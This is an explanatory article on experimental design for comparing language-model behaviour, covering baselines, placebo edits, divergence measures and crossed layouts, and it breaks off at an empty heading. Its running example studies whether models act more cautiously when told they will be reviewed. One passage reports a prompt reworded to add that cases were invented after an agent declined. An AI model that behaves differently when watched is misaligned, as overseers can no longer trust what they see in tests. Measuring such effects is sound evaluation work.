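# Controlled comparisons of language-model behaviour: baselines, fixed conditions and tests of separability

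## What a controlled comparison of language models is

A controlled comparison of language models is an experiment in which researchers give one or more models the same questions under two or more stated settings and test whether the responses differ by more than chance and incidental wording would explain. As in a drug trial, they change one thing and hold the rest constant. The change may be an instruction, an extra round of training, or a switch that makes the model reason at length before it answers. Researchers use such comparisons to learn, for instance, whether a new version of a model behaves like the old one, or whether mentioning a user's nationality changes the advice the user gets.

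A language model's response can vary even when the prompt and settings stay the same. A large language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and raising it gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Two runs of the same prompt can diverge at any token, and every later token then depends on different preceding text. The model therefore has a probability distribution over answers to a question, and each response is one draw from it.

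### Why one response is weak evidence

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fifty times for the best music album ever, starting a fresh session each time and allowing only a band and a title as the answer. At temperature 0.8, the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in 90% of the runs and *Abbey Road* in the other 10%. When they added that the user was American, *The Dark Side of the Moon* fell to 36% and *Abbey Road* rose to 64%.

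If these shares are the true probabilities, an experimenter who asks once with the nationality and once without will get two different answers with probability 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.61. The experimenter would therefore miss a large, real effect about four times in ten. Someone who asks twice without changing the prompt would still get two different albums with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and could mistake that difference for an effect. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) makes the general point that, with one response per prompt, any difference between the two responses could come from random sampling rather than from the change to the prompt. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models, one of whom complained that a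 single output from model A could just as well have come from model B.

Rare behaviour is even harder to catch. If a model gives a harmful response to a prompt 5% of the time, a set of three samples will contain no harmful response 86% of the time (0.95 cubed). *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that tests with three or fewer samples per prompt understated the failures that appeared with more samples.

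Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most likely token, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. The main cause of the remaining variation is the changing load on the server, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Computers round the numbers they add, so the order of addition affects the sum. That order can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on what other users are doing. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, at temperature zero, models switched between refusing and complying on 5 to 12% of prompts across five random seeds, depending on the model, though some of those switches were due to errors in judging the responses. At temperature 1, the range was 12 to 24%.

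Many current reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do not let users control the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that OpenAI's interface rejects requests that set a temperature, while DeepSeek's accepts the setting and ignores it. Two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1, with the temperature nominally set to zero, produced the same final answer, but the derivations differed token by token.

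Even perfectly repeatable outputs would not be enough to compare two models, because people mostly use models at ordinary temperatures. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that always taking the most likely token checks only whether the peaks of two distributions coincide.

### The terms and a running example

The running example is an invented experiment. A company has an assistant with a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's first message. The company wants to know whether adding the sentence "Your answers will be reviewed" changes how often a model recommends the more cautious of two courses of action. It writes 40 questions, each with two options, such as repaying a loan early or investing the money, and marks the cautious option in advance. It chooses three models and four conditions.

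| Condition | System prompt |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The usual instructions |
| Baseline repeated | The same instructions, run a second time |
| Placebo sentence | The usual instructions plus a sentence that should not matter |
| Review sentence | The usual instructions plus "Your answers will be reviewed" |

Each model answers each question five times under each condition, which makes 3 × 4 × 40 × 5 = 2,400 responses. The repeated baseline provides a null test, a comparison in which the true difference is zero. The placebo sentence measures how much adding any sentence changes the answers. Real experiments have a similar form. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), models simulated 52 survey respondents under 12 promotional offers, with five samples for each pairing of respondent and offer. The study used the resulting 3,120 responses per model and input configuration to build distributions of what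 the simulated shoppers bought.

A *condition* is one stated setting of whatever the experimenter varies, and the *baseline* is the condition the others are compared with. A *fixed condition* is one that the experimenter writes down before the runs and keeps the same for every question, sample and model. An *arm* is one model under one condition, with all its sampling settings. The invented experiment has nine arms but produces twelve sets of 200 responses, because the baseline and its repeat are two samples from the same arm.

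A *question* is one test item, together with its paraphrases and repeated samples. The 200 responses in a set come from only 40 questions. Five answers to the same question tend to resemble each other, so the 200 responses carry less information than answers to 200 separate questions would. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the noise due to sampling responses from the noise due to sampling questions. Rewording a question adds further variation, and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that a model's overall accuracy can hide instability across wordings of the same question.

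"Fixed condition" is not a standard term. Garcia-Lorite and Merino write of fixed experimental conditions and call the changes they make semantic interventions. Rauba and colleagues use both "perturbation" and "intervention", and other experimental fields use "treatment". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses "arm" for a model and everything about how it runs, including whether its reasoning is on or off. Keeping the condition fixed matters more than what it is called. If the company rewords the review sentence after reading the first model's answers, the later responses come from a different condition, even if its name stays the same.

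P(y | x, m, c) is the probability that model m gives response y to question x under condition c, where the vertical bar means "given". For any one question, model and condition, the probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1. The *behavioural distribution* of an arm is the full set of these probabilities for a given set of questions. The formula omits sampling settings such as temperature if they are the same throughout. If the experimenter varies them, they are part of c.

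The experimenter chooses what counts as a response y. It can be the entire text, but there are far too many possible texts to estimate a probability for each. Gao and colleagues note that Llama 3, an openly released model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often request 250 tokens at a time. Most experimenters therefore sort responses into a few categories, as the company does with "cautious" and "not cautious", and everything they later say about the distribution is about those categories.

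The notation includes the question x because effects on different questions can cancel out when the answers are pooled. Suppose the review sentence makes a model more cautious about money and less cautious about health, by equal amounts. The share of cautious answers over all 40 questions does not change, although the model now answers nearly every question differently.

### Three questions about the same responses

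Researchers can test whether an average changed, whether the distribution of responses changed, or whether a classifier can tell the conditions apart. These tests can give different answers for the same set of responses.

In the running example the average is the share of cautious recommendations, and the effect of the review sentence on model m is

Δ(m) = the mean over the 40 questions of [P(cautious | x, m, review) − P(cautious | x, m, baseline)].

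If one model recommends the cautious option in 110 of its 200 baseline responses and in 124 of its 200 responses under the review sentence, the estimate of Δ is 62% − 55%, or 7 percentage points. With only two categories, the share of cautious answers to a single question fixes the whole distribution for that question. Once there are three, it no longer does. Let the answers to one question be bold, intermediate or cautious, with scores of 1, 2 and 3:

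| Answer | Score | Baseline | Review sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1 | 10% | 40% |
| Intermediate | 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Cautious | 3 | 10% | 40% |
| Average score | | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both columns have the same average. But four in five users get the intermediate recommendation under the baseline, while four in five get one of the extremes with the review sentence.

Averages over many kinds of question can hide changes in the same way. Kaplan fine-tuned a small open model on harmful medical advice and, in a preliminary run, tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, but the share of acceptable answers to questions about self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points. The preliminary run contained few questions, and the 95% interval for that drop was about 7 to 30 points. On a new, larger set of self-interest questions, the drop was 12 points.

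The distribution is unchanged if P(y | x, m, c) is the same under both conditions for every response and every question. Rauba and colleagues state this as the hypothesis of no effect for a single prompt, and Gao and colleagues state it for a set of prompts. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercially hosted versions of Llama models with the weights, or trained parameters, that Meta had released, and found that 11 gave responses from a detectably different distribution. They also warn that a test which records only whether each answer is correct can miss such a difference, because two different distributions can be equally accurate.

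A classifier turns the comparison into a prediction task by guessing from each response which condition produced it. In the three-answer example, a simple rule guesses "baseline" for every intermediate answer and "review sentence" for the others. With equal numbers of responses from the two conditions, this rule is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

If the average has truly changed, or a classifier truly beats chance on responses it has not seen before, then the distribution has changed, but the distribution can also change without either result. The average can stay the same even when the answers are completely rearranged, and a classifier may fail because it is a poor one or had too little data to learn from. A classifier can also succeed when Δ is zero. If the review sentence leads the models to close with a remark about reviewers but has no effect on what they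 recommend, a classifier would separate the conditions almost perfectly while Δ stayed at zero. The company in the example cares about the recommendations, so it should measure Δ, while a customer who wants to know whether a host is really serving the advertised model should look at the distribution.

### The 2023 comparison of ChatGPT's models

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is an early comparison that illustrates most of these points. Chen and colleagues gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, on eight tasks at temperature 0.1. The arms differ in the model m, and the March version is the baseline. Besides a main score for each task, they computed a mismatch rate, the share of prompts for which the two versions gave different final answers.

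One task was a survey of 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them in both March and June, and 27% of its answers changed. Some answers change even when the same version is asked again, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. Between the two runs, the March version's answers changed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%. The change between versions was nearly four times the larger of these rates, so chance is a poor explanation, although each rate comes from a single repeat.

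On questions from the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues concluded that the June versions had corrected old errors and made new ones. They gave no self-disagreement rate for the exam, so it is uncertain how many of those changes would also have appeared between two runs of the same version.

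In their most striking result, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called nearly every number composite, and half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, so it got about half of them right. A different mix of primes and composites could have given nearly any accuracy. The June version had also largely stopped writing out its steps, although the prompt asked for them, and the average response shrank from 638 characters to 4. GPT-4's behaviour had plainly changed, but the drop in accuracy does not measure lost mathematical ability.

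Kaplan regards the self-disagreement rates as the closest published equivalent of a null test. Later studies have tracked newer models. In one, from 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. According to Kaplan, none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected.

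## Choosing the baseline

Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, which showed how often its answers change by chance, but not how often they change after an edit that should make no difference, such as rewording a sentence. In some models, these harmless edits change almost as many answers as the edits researchers care about. The meaning of a difference between two conditions therefore depends on the baseline.

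### Three kinds of baseline

The simplest baseline is the unchanged prompt, run repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this for a clinical agent, a language model that makes a series of decisions about a patient. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each without changing anything, then compared the runs in pairs. The agent's decision differed in 8.7% of the pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so one model's rate doesn't reliably predict another's.

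A placebo edit changes the prompt in a way that should not matter, such as paraphrasing it or adding an irrelevant sentence. Comparing the edit of interest with a placebo controls for both sampling noise and the model's sensitivity to any edit at all. When the experimenter has changed the model itself, an active control, such as a copy fine-tuned on harmless data, accounts for the effect of making any change.

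### Why a prompt edit is a compound treatment

An experimenter cannot change a patient's gender in a prompt without changing words. Replacing "he" with "she", writing "patient gender: female" and giving the patient a woman's name all change the gender, but each changes the text differently. Epidemiologists use the term "compound treatment" for an intervention that combines several changes, and *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) applies it to every edit of this kind. "The effect of gender" has a single value only if all the ways of expressing a given gender produce the same outcome, an assumption known as treatment variation irrelevance.

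The assumption often fails. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different cues for the same demographic group led to different average outcomes. An edit can also change more than the experimenter intended. If a simulated employee's education is changed from university to secondary school, the model may also infer a different job and industry.

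When a treatment has several versions, epidemiologists can define it so narrowly that only one version remains, vary the version and show that the effect is stable, or estimate an average effect over several versions. Yang and colleagues take the third approach, testing whether the targeted edits change the answers more, on average, than harmless rewordings do. They acknowledge that their result applies to the particular wordings they used, not to gender itself.

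### A gender swap against a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues first tried this on 919 questions from MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam in which each question describes a patient. They left out questions where gender matters to the diagnosis. They swapped every gendered word in one version of each question, and had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one randomly chosen sentence in another. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the paraphrase. The p-value was 0.27, so a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time if the swap had no more effect than the paraphrase.

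A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038). It was steadier overall but did respond slightly more to gender than to rewording.

The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues tested this on 100 patient descriptions, using paraphrases that changed between 5% and 60% of the tokens. As the paraphrases changed more tokens, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% on whether the patient could manage at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether the patient should visit a clinic. A heavy paraphrase would therefore hide a real effect of a one-word edit. Comparing an extensive rewrite with a light paraphrase would overstate the rewrite's effect.

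To match the sizes of the edits, they counted the fewest token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited text, and divided by the number of tokens in the original. GPT-5.2 then had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that share. In one 58-token description, the gender swap changed one token, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

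### Flip rate, divergence and signed shift

The percentages above are flip rates, which are mismatch rates between an original and an edited prompt. If aᵢ and aᵢ′ are the model's answers to question i with the two prompts, then over N questions

flip rate = (number of questions with aᵢ ≠ aᵢ′) / N.

The flip rate is easy to understand but insensitive to small effects. Suppose a model recommends the cautious option with probability p under the baseline and q after an edit, and the experimenter draws one answer from each. The answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Bellibatlu and colleagues show that this equals

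½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (q − p)².

The terms in square brackets are the rates at which two samples from the same prompt differ. The edit adds only the square of its effect, so a shift of 10 percentage points adds 1 point to the flip rate. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.7, the expected flip rate is 46%, which is lower than the 48% expected between two samples from the baseline, even though the edit had a real effect. A flip rate no higher than the baseline's is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed.

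Flip rates also leave out any change that does not alter the chosen answer. In *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of medical allocation, the largest shift in probabilities for any model and attribute occurred when DeepSeek V4 Flash was told that one person was a caregiver. Its choice flipped in only 19% of cases, because it often started far from the 50% threshold. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) point out that flip rates also treat a model that corrects a mistake after a user objects the same as one that abandons a correct answer.

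The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares the probabilities themselves. Let P and Q be the distributions over the possible answers k before and after the edit, and let M be their average, ½(P + Q). Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σₖ P(k) log₂[P(k)/M(k)] + ½ Σₖ Q(k) log₂[Q(k)/M(k)].

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer stays the same, but the JSD is 0.021. In the earlier example, where the average score stayed at 2.0 while most answers moved to the extremes, the JSD is 0.28.

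With a divergence for every question, Yang and colleagues can run a paired test. For question i they compute

Dᵢ = JSD(original, targeted edit) − JSD(original, placebo edit)

and test whether the average of Dᵢ is greater than zero, using its standard error. Pairing means that a question on which the model is sensitive to everything counts against both edits. For flip rates, they repeatedly resample the questions, keeping both edits of each question together, and see how often the targeted edit fails to exceed the placebo.

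A divergence is never negative, so it contains no information about direction. For that, Yang and colleagues use a *signed regression*. Let yᵢ be a numerical output, such as the log-odds of one answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative). Let dᵢ be +1 if the edit goes one way, say from male to female, and −1 if it goes the other way. The regression is

yᵢ(targeted edit) − yᵢ(placebo edit) = β dᵢ + εᵢ,

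where εᵢ is whatever the edit's direction does not explain. Because dᵢ is always +1 or −1 and the equation has no constant term, the estimate of β is the average difference after reversing the sign for the edits that go the other way. If equal numbers of edits go each way, any push that is the same for both directions cancels out.

### The reanalysis of MedPerturb

MedPerturb is a set of medical cases. Its creators used it to argue that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with placebo edits. They gave 100 cases to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and asked three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as laboratory tests. Four edits swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain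 phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations.

Testing four edits on three questions and two models with five measures gives 120 tests. Only five were significant after a correction for multiple testing, all for colourful language on the smaller model. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on any measure. But the 120 tests overlap heavily, because they apply five measures to the same 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The five significant results come from two of these combinations. Also, 72 of the tests use measures based only on the chosen answers (the flip rate and two others), and these measures had little power to detect effects in Yang and colleagues' simulations.

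They also tested the edits against the unchanged prompt, drawing ten answers for each version of each case. This time the effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations, including both style edits on every question for both models, and the gender swap on two questions for the larger model. In 12 of the 14, the effect did not exceed that of the matched paraphrase. Someone who used only the unchanged prompt as a baseline would have concluded that the larger model responds to gender, but the evidence does not distinguish this from a response to rewording.

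The two tests differ in more than the baseline. The first compares probabilities from a single pass through the model (or majority votes among three answers), and the second compares shares of ten sampled answers. The paraphrase test is also more demanding, since it requires the targeted edit to have a larger effect than the placebo, while the other test requires only a detectable change. Yang and colleagues do not try to estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 comes from the baseline alone.

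A third baseline, which adds the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment" before the original text, shows why edit size matters. Against this baseline, many of the effects of writing style became significant for both models. But the style edits changed far more text than the added sentence did, so the comparison is weak evidence about style. The gender edits changed little text, and their effects did not exceed even this baseline.

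As a positive control, to check that their test was not too strict, Yang and colleagues swapped the gender words again and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases on the smaller model and 96% on the larger one, far more often than with the paraphrase. As a negative control, they asked the same question after raising the patient's age by one year. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was barely significant at the 5% level. The positive control is very easy to pass because it asks about the fact that the edit changed. It shows that the test can detect an effect, but not that it would detect a moderate bias.

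### A small bias in one direction

Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, provides better evidence that the method can find a real bias. Yang and colleagues gave Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They expected swapping a biography from male to female to make "professor" less likely. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did. The signed regression gave β of about −0.5 in log-odds, with a very small p-value.

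If a model were evenly divided between the two professions, a shift of −0.5 in the log-odds would lower its probability of answering "professor" from 50% to about 38%. But few biographies left the model evenly divided. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so a shift of that size rarely changed the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the difference in flip rate was no longer significant for the 8-billion-parameter model (p = 0.093), while the regression still detected the bias easily.

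An unsigned comparison can miss an effect that always goes in the same direction. Suppose a model gives the cautious answer to each of 40 questions with probability 50%. The edit of interest raises this to 54% on every question. A placebo raises it to 54% on half of the questions and lowers it to 46% on the other half. The average JSD is identical for the two edits, so the paired test finds no difference between them. But the edit of interest raises the average probability of a cautious answer by 4 percentage points, while the placebo leaves it unchanged.

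This weakness affects Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as whether to approve a loan. They used 70 scenarios and compared 14 demographic profiles with a white, 60-year-old man. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, similar to the pattern DiscrimEval's creators had reported for Anthropic's Claude 2.0. None of the 14 profiles differed significantly from a matched paraphrase on any of the five measures. But none of those measures records whether an edit moves the answer towards "yes" or "no", and the average shift of 1.00 depends on that direction. If the paraphrases moved the answers towards "yes" in some scenarios and towards "no" in others, their average shift could be close to zero even if they changed the answers just as much. Yang and colleagues report the average signed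 shift for the demographic profiles but not for the paraphrases, so the result leaves open whether Llama consistently favours one group.

Experiments that use a signed measure still need a placebo. In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large, an old, small model, on cases about pain treatment. The average probability of refusing treatment differed significantly between demographic groups in 5 of 28 comparisons. Matched paraphrases, which served as the placebo, significantly shifted the same average in 18 of the 28, including four of those five. Rewording alone had shifted the answers in a consistent direction, and an experimenter without a placebo could easily have mistaken that shift for racial bias.

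### What a paraphrase can and cannot rule out

A paraphrase used as a placebo may change the meaning a little. In a patient's account, a small change of wording can make a symptom seem more serious or the patient less reliable. The placebo then has a real effect, and the targeted edit needs a larger one to be distinguished from it. Yang and colleagues call their test conservative for this reason. Its positive results are more credible, but its null results are less informative.

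Size matching can also leave the placebo too weak. For edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the half-point tolerance, and the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average. This shortfall strengthens the null results for uncertain language, because even a weaker placebo matched its effect, but it weakens the one positive finding, for colourful language. Yang and colleagues doubt that the shortfall explains that finding, because half the paraphrases for colourful language reached at least 97% of their target size. The gender edits were small, and 98% of their paraphrases were within tolerance.

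An irrelevant addition can still affect a model's output. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested language models as judges of pairs of answers with irrelevant labels attached. On a scale where 0 means the label had no influence, three of five judges scored between 0.42 and 0.49 for movement towards the side the label favoured. A placebo like this measures a model's suggestibility, which may be much greater than its sensitivity to neutral rewording. Using several placebos guards against relying on an unusual one.

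An edit may still have an effect even if it changes the output no more than a perfect placebo does. The MedPerturb tests used only 100 cases, and a larger sample might have shown a difference between the edit and the placebo. The two may also cause equally large changes for different reasons. If a patient's diagnosis changes when the gender changes, that patient has received different advice because of gender, even if a paraphrase would change the advice for many other patients. The MedQA result undermines only the claim that the smaller model is *especially* sensitive to gender.

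To show that a difference is negligible, researchers need to state beforehand the largest difference they would still call negligible. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026), a study of simulated survey respondents, used a margin of half a point on the response scale. The average difference between a placebo message and no message was at most 0.058 points at any of three temperatures, well within the margin. A stricter check would require the whole confidence interval to lie within the margin.

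The JSD and the log-odds require the model's token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold and which are hard to interpret for long, open-ended answers. An experimenter can estimate the probabilities by sampling each prompt repeatedly, but small samples make the divergence look too large. For example, if the true rate of cautious answers falls from 95% to 85%, a sample of five answers per condition might contain five cautious answers under the first and four under the second. The estimated JSD would then be 0.11, about five times the true value. In their test against the unchanged prompt, Yang and colleagues addressed this by pooling the 20 answers to each case, randomly reassigning them to the two conditions many times, and comparing the observed divergence with those from the reassigned answers.

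### Studies with other baselines

Some researchers use only repeated runs as the baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as simulated employees, then changed one item in each employee's profile. They measured each shift against the spread of real people's answers. Switching the employee between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations on average, and changing the gender moved them by 0.06. For seven models, changing the gender moved the answers no more than repeating the run did.

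Without a placebo, we cannot tell whether the small gender effect in the other 30 models is larger than the effect of an arbitrary edit. The result for managers is much harder to attribute to general sensitivity, because in 99.6% of the comparisons the models' answers moved in the same direction as the difference between real managers and other employees. An arbitrary rewording would not be expected to produce that pattern. Correctly predicting the direction of an effect can therefore partly substitute for a placebo.

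Other studies use several wordings or a different layout of the same question as the baseline. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compared four designs for simulating study participants, using the spread in scores across three wordings of one design as the baseline. Rewording moved the score by up to 13.3 percentage points, but the designs differed by more than the wordings in every case tested. The comparison slightly favours finding a larger spread among the designs, because the range of four values tends to be wider than the range of three.

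Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, audited models that choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing text. They reran each multiple-choice question with two options swapped, which changed between 0% and 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. The order of options in a multiple-choice question can therefore matter more than rewording usually does, and a paraphrase that keeps the same order would not reveal this effect.

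Whatever the baseline, the rest of the prompt has to stay the same across conditions. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues discarded two apparent demographic effects, in each of which a decision about controlled drugs changed in three of four cases. They discarded them because the baseline prompt included an explanation that the cases were invented, which the other prompts lacked. This explanation had been added on a second attempt, after the agent declined the original baseline request.

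### The baselines in the running example

In the invented experiment, one model gave 110 cautious recommendations in 200 baseline responses and 124 with the review sentence. Suppose the repeated baseline gives 112 and the placebo sentence gives 120. Leaving aside statistical uncertainty, the company can make these comparisons:

| Comparison | Difference | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated baseline − baseline | 1 point | Variation with nothing changed |
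| Review sentence − baseline | 7 points | Effect of adding this exact sentence |
| Placebo sentence − baseline | 5 points | Effect of adding a sentence that should not matter |
| Review sentence − placebo sentence | 2 points | Effect of the review sentence beyond that of the placebo |

If the company only wants to know what adding the sentence to its product will do, the relevant figure is 7 points, and the repeated baseline is the right check on it. The treatment is the exact sentence that users' conversations will contain, so it doesn't matter whether the model responds to the idea of review or to having one more sentence in its prompt. The company would need the placebo only to explain the effect.

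A researcher who claims that models behave more cautiously when they expect scrutiny has to rely on the 2 points. The placebo sentence should be about as long as the review sentence and appear in the same position. To make a claim about scrutiny in general, the researcher would also need several ways of announcing a review, such as "A colleague will check what you write", and several placebos.

The share of cautious answers is a signed measure, so it suits both questions. It would miss effects that cancel out, as in the earlier case of money and health. To find them, the company would compare the divergence on each question first with that between the baseline and its repeat, and then with that produced by the placebo. If the company fine-tuned the model to expect review instead of adding a sentence, neither the repeated baseline nor the placebo sentence would show the effect of extra training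 alone, so it would need a copy fine-tuned on harmless data for comparison.

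## Laying out several models and conditions

The company in the running example has three models, four conditions and 40 questions to combine. In the usual *crossed* layout, every model answers every question under every condition. If one model answered only the questions about money and another only those about health, the company couldn't tell whether a difference in their answers came from the models or the topics.

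Crossing also makes each question a *block*, a group of responses that differ only in model and condition. Some questions draw a cautious answer from almost any model. For each question, the company subtracts the baseline share of cautious answers from the share with the review sentence, so this tendency cancels out.

### The order of the calls

The company sends its 2,400 calls in five rounds. In each round it shuffles the 40 questions, and for each question it makes 12 calls in random order, one for every pairing of model and condition. Those 12 calls therefore run within minutes of each other.

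This interleaving protects the comparison from changes by the provider. Suppose the company ran every baseline call on Monday and every call with the review sentence on Tuesday, and the provider changed something overnight that raised the rate of cautious answers by 5 percentage points. The review sentence would seem to have a 5-point effect even if it had none. With interleaved calls, the change would raise the rate in both conditions by about the same amount.

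A model's performance can vary over time even when its version stays the same. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of the same physics task on a date-stamped version of GPT-4o. The average score varied with the hour and the day of the week, but averages over whole weeks hardly changed. An experimenter who ran one condition in the morning and another in the evening could therefore find a difference caused by the time of day rather than the conditions.

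Experimenters who vary several features of a prompt also have to decide whether to cross those features, which means testing every combination. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of 18,714 short descriptions of emergency patients, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nearly all the descriptions came in pairs that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Every model rated every description under four prompts: a standard prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, one that told the model to ignore demographics, and one that left out the patient's name, age and gender. The study crosses models with prompts but does not cross the three features that the prompts vary, which would take eight prompts. It therefore cannot show whether the instruction to ignore demographics works differently when the model also reasons step by step.

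### What to freeze and record

| Setting | What to record | How it can create a false difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated version name, or a hash of the weights | A provider may update the model behind an unchanged name |
| System prompt | Full text, including line breaks | Even a harmless edit can change answers |
| Chat template | The markup that separates system, user and assistant text | Two programs may wrap the same prompt differently |
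| Temperature and other sampling settings | The values sent, and whether the provider applies them | Some interfaces ignore them |
| Token limit | The limit, and how many answers it cut off | A condition that produces longer answers loses more of them |
| Reasoning setting | On or off, and any limit on its length | It changes the text that precedes the answer |
| Tools | Which tools the model had, and what they returned | Search results change from day to day |
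| Provider | The host, and its numerical precision if known | Hosts may run the same model differently |
| Date and time | For every call | Without them, nobody can check for drift |

Different models need different chat templates, and some don't accept a temperature. These differences are acceptable if each model keeps its own settings under every condition, because a setting that shifts both conditions equally cancels out when the effect is measured as the difference between them.

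*EQUITRIAGE* shows why the provider belongs in the table. Young and Matthews ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash through one provider for the main study and another for a follow-up. In the main study, swapping both gender and name changed 11.7% of the ratings. In the follow-up, swapping only gender changed 19.2%, and swapping only the name changed 18.5%. It would be odd for either swap alone to change many more ratings than both together. The follow-up compared ratings of the edited descriptions with ratings of the originals. If the ratings of the originals came from the main study, every comparison also includes the difference between the two providers, which could have raised both follow-up rates.

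DeepSeek V3.1, whose provider did not change, showed no such jump. Its rates were 12.0% for the full swap, 11.0% for gender and 9.9% for the name. Young and Matthews conclude that bias arises through opposite mechanisms in the two models. Their conclusion about Gemini is weak until someone compares the two providers on unedited descriptions.

### Comparing effects between models

Let Y[m, c] be the share of cautious answers from model m under condition c, with c0 for the baseline and c1 for the review sentence. The effect within one model is Y[m, c1] − Y[m, c0]. The difference between two models' effects, which statisticians call an interaction, is

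(Y[m1, c1] − Y[m1, c0]) − (Y[m2, c1] − Y[m2, c0]).

Suppose the company gets these results:

| Model | Baseline | Review sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| B | 70% | 74% | 4 points |
| C | 96% | 98% | 2 points |

The difference between the effects in models A and B is (62 − 55) − (74 − 70) = 3 points. Suppose the standard error of each effect is also 3 points. The effect in A is then statistically significant (p = 0.02) and the effect in B is not (p = 0.18), but these two results do not establish that the review sentence influences A but not B.

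The data don't support the claim that the two models differ. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 11 points, and the p-value is 0.48. Model B may well respond as strongly as A, or more strongly. A p-value just below 0.05 and one well above it can come from nearly the same effect, so a claim that two models differ needs a test of the difference itself.

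The crossed layout can make that test more precise. If the review sentence has a large effect on the same questions in both models, the two estimates rise and fall together depending on which questions the company wrote. The company can calculate the difference between the two effects for each question, then compute the standard error from the 40 differences. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the standard error would be 3 points instead of 4.2.

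### Ceiling effects

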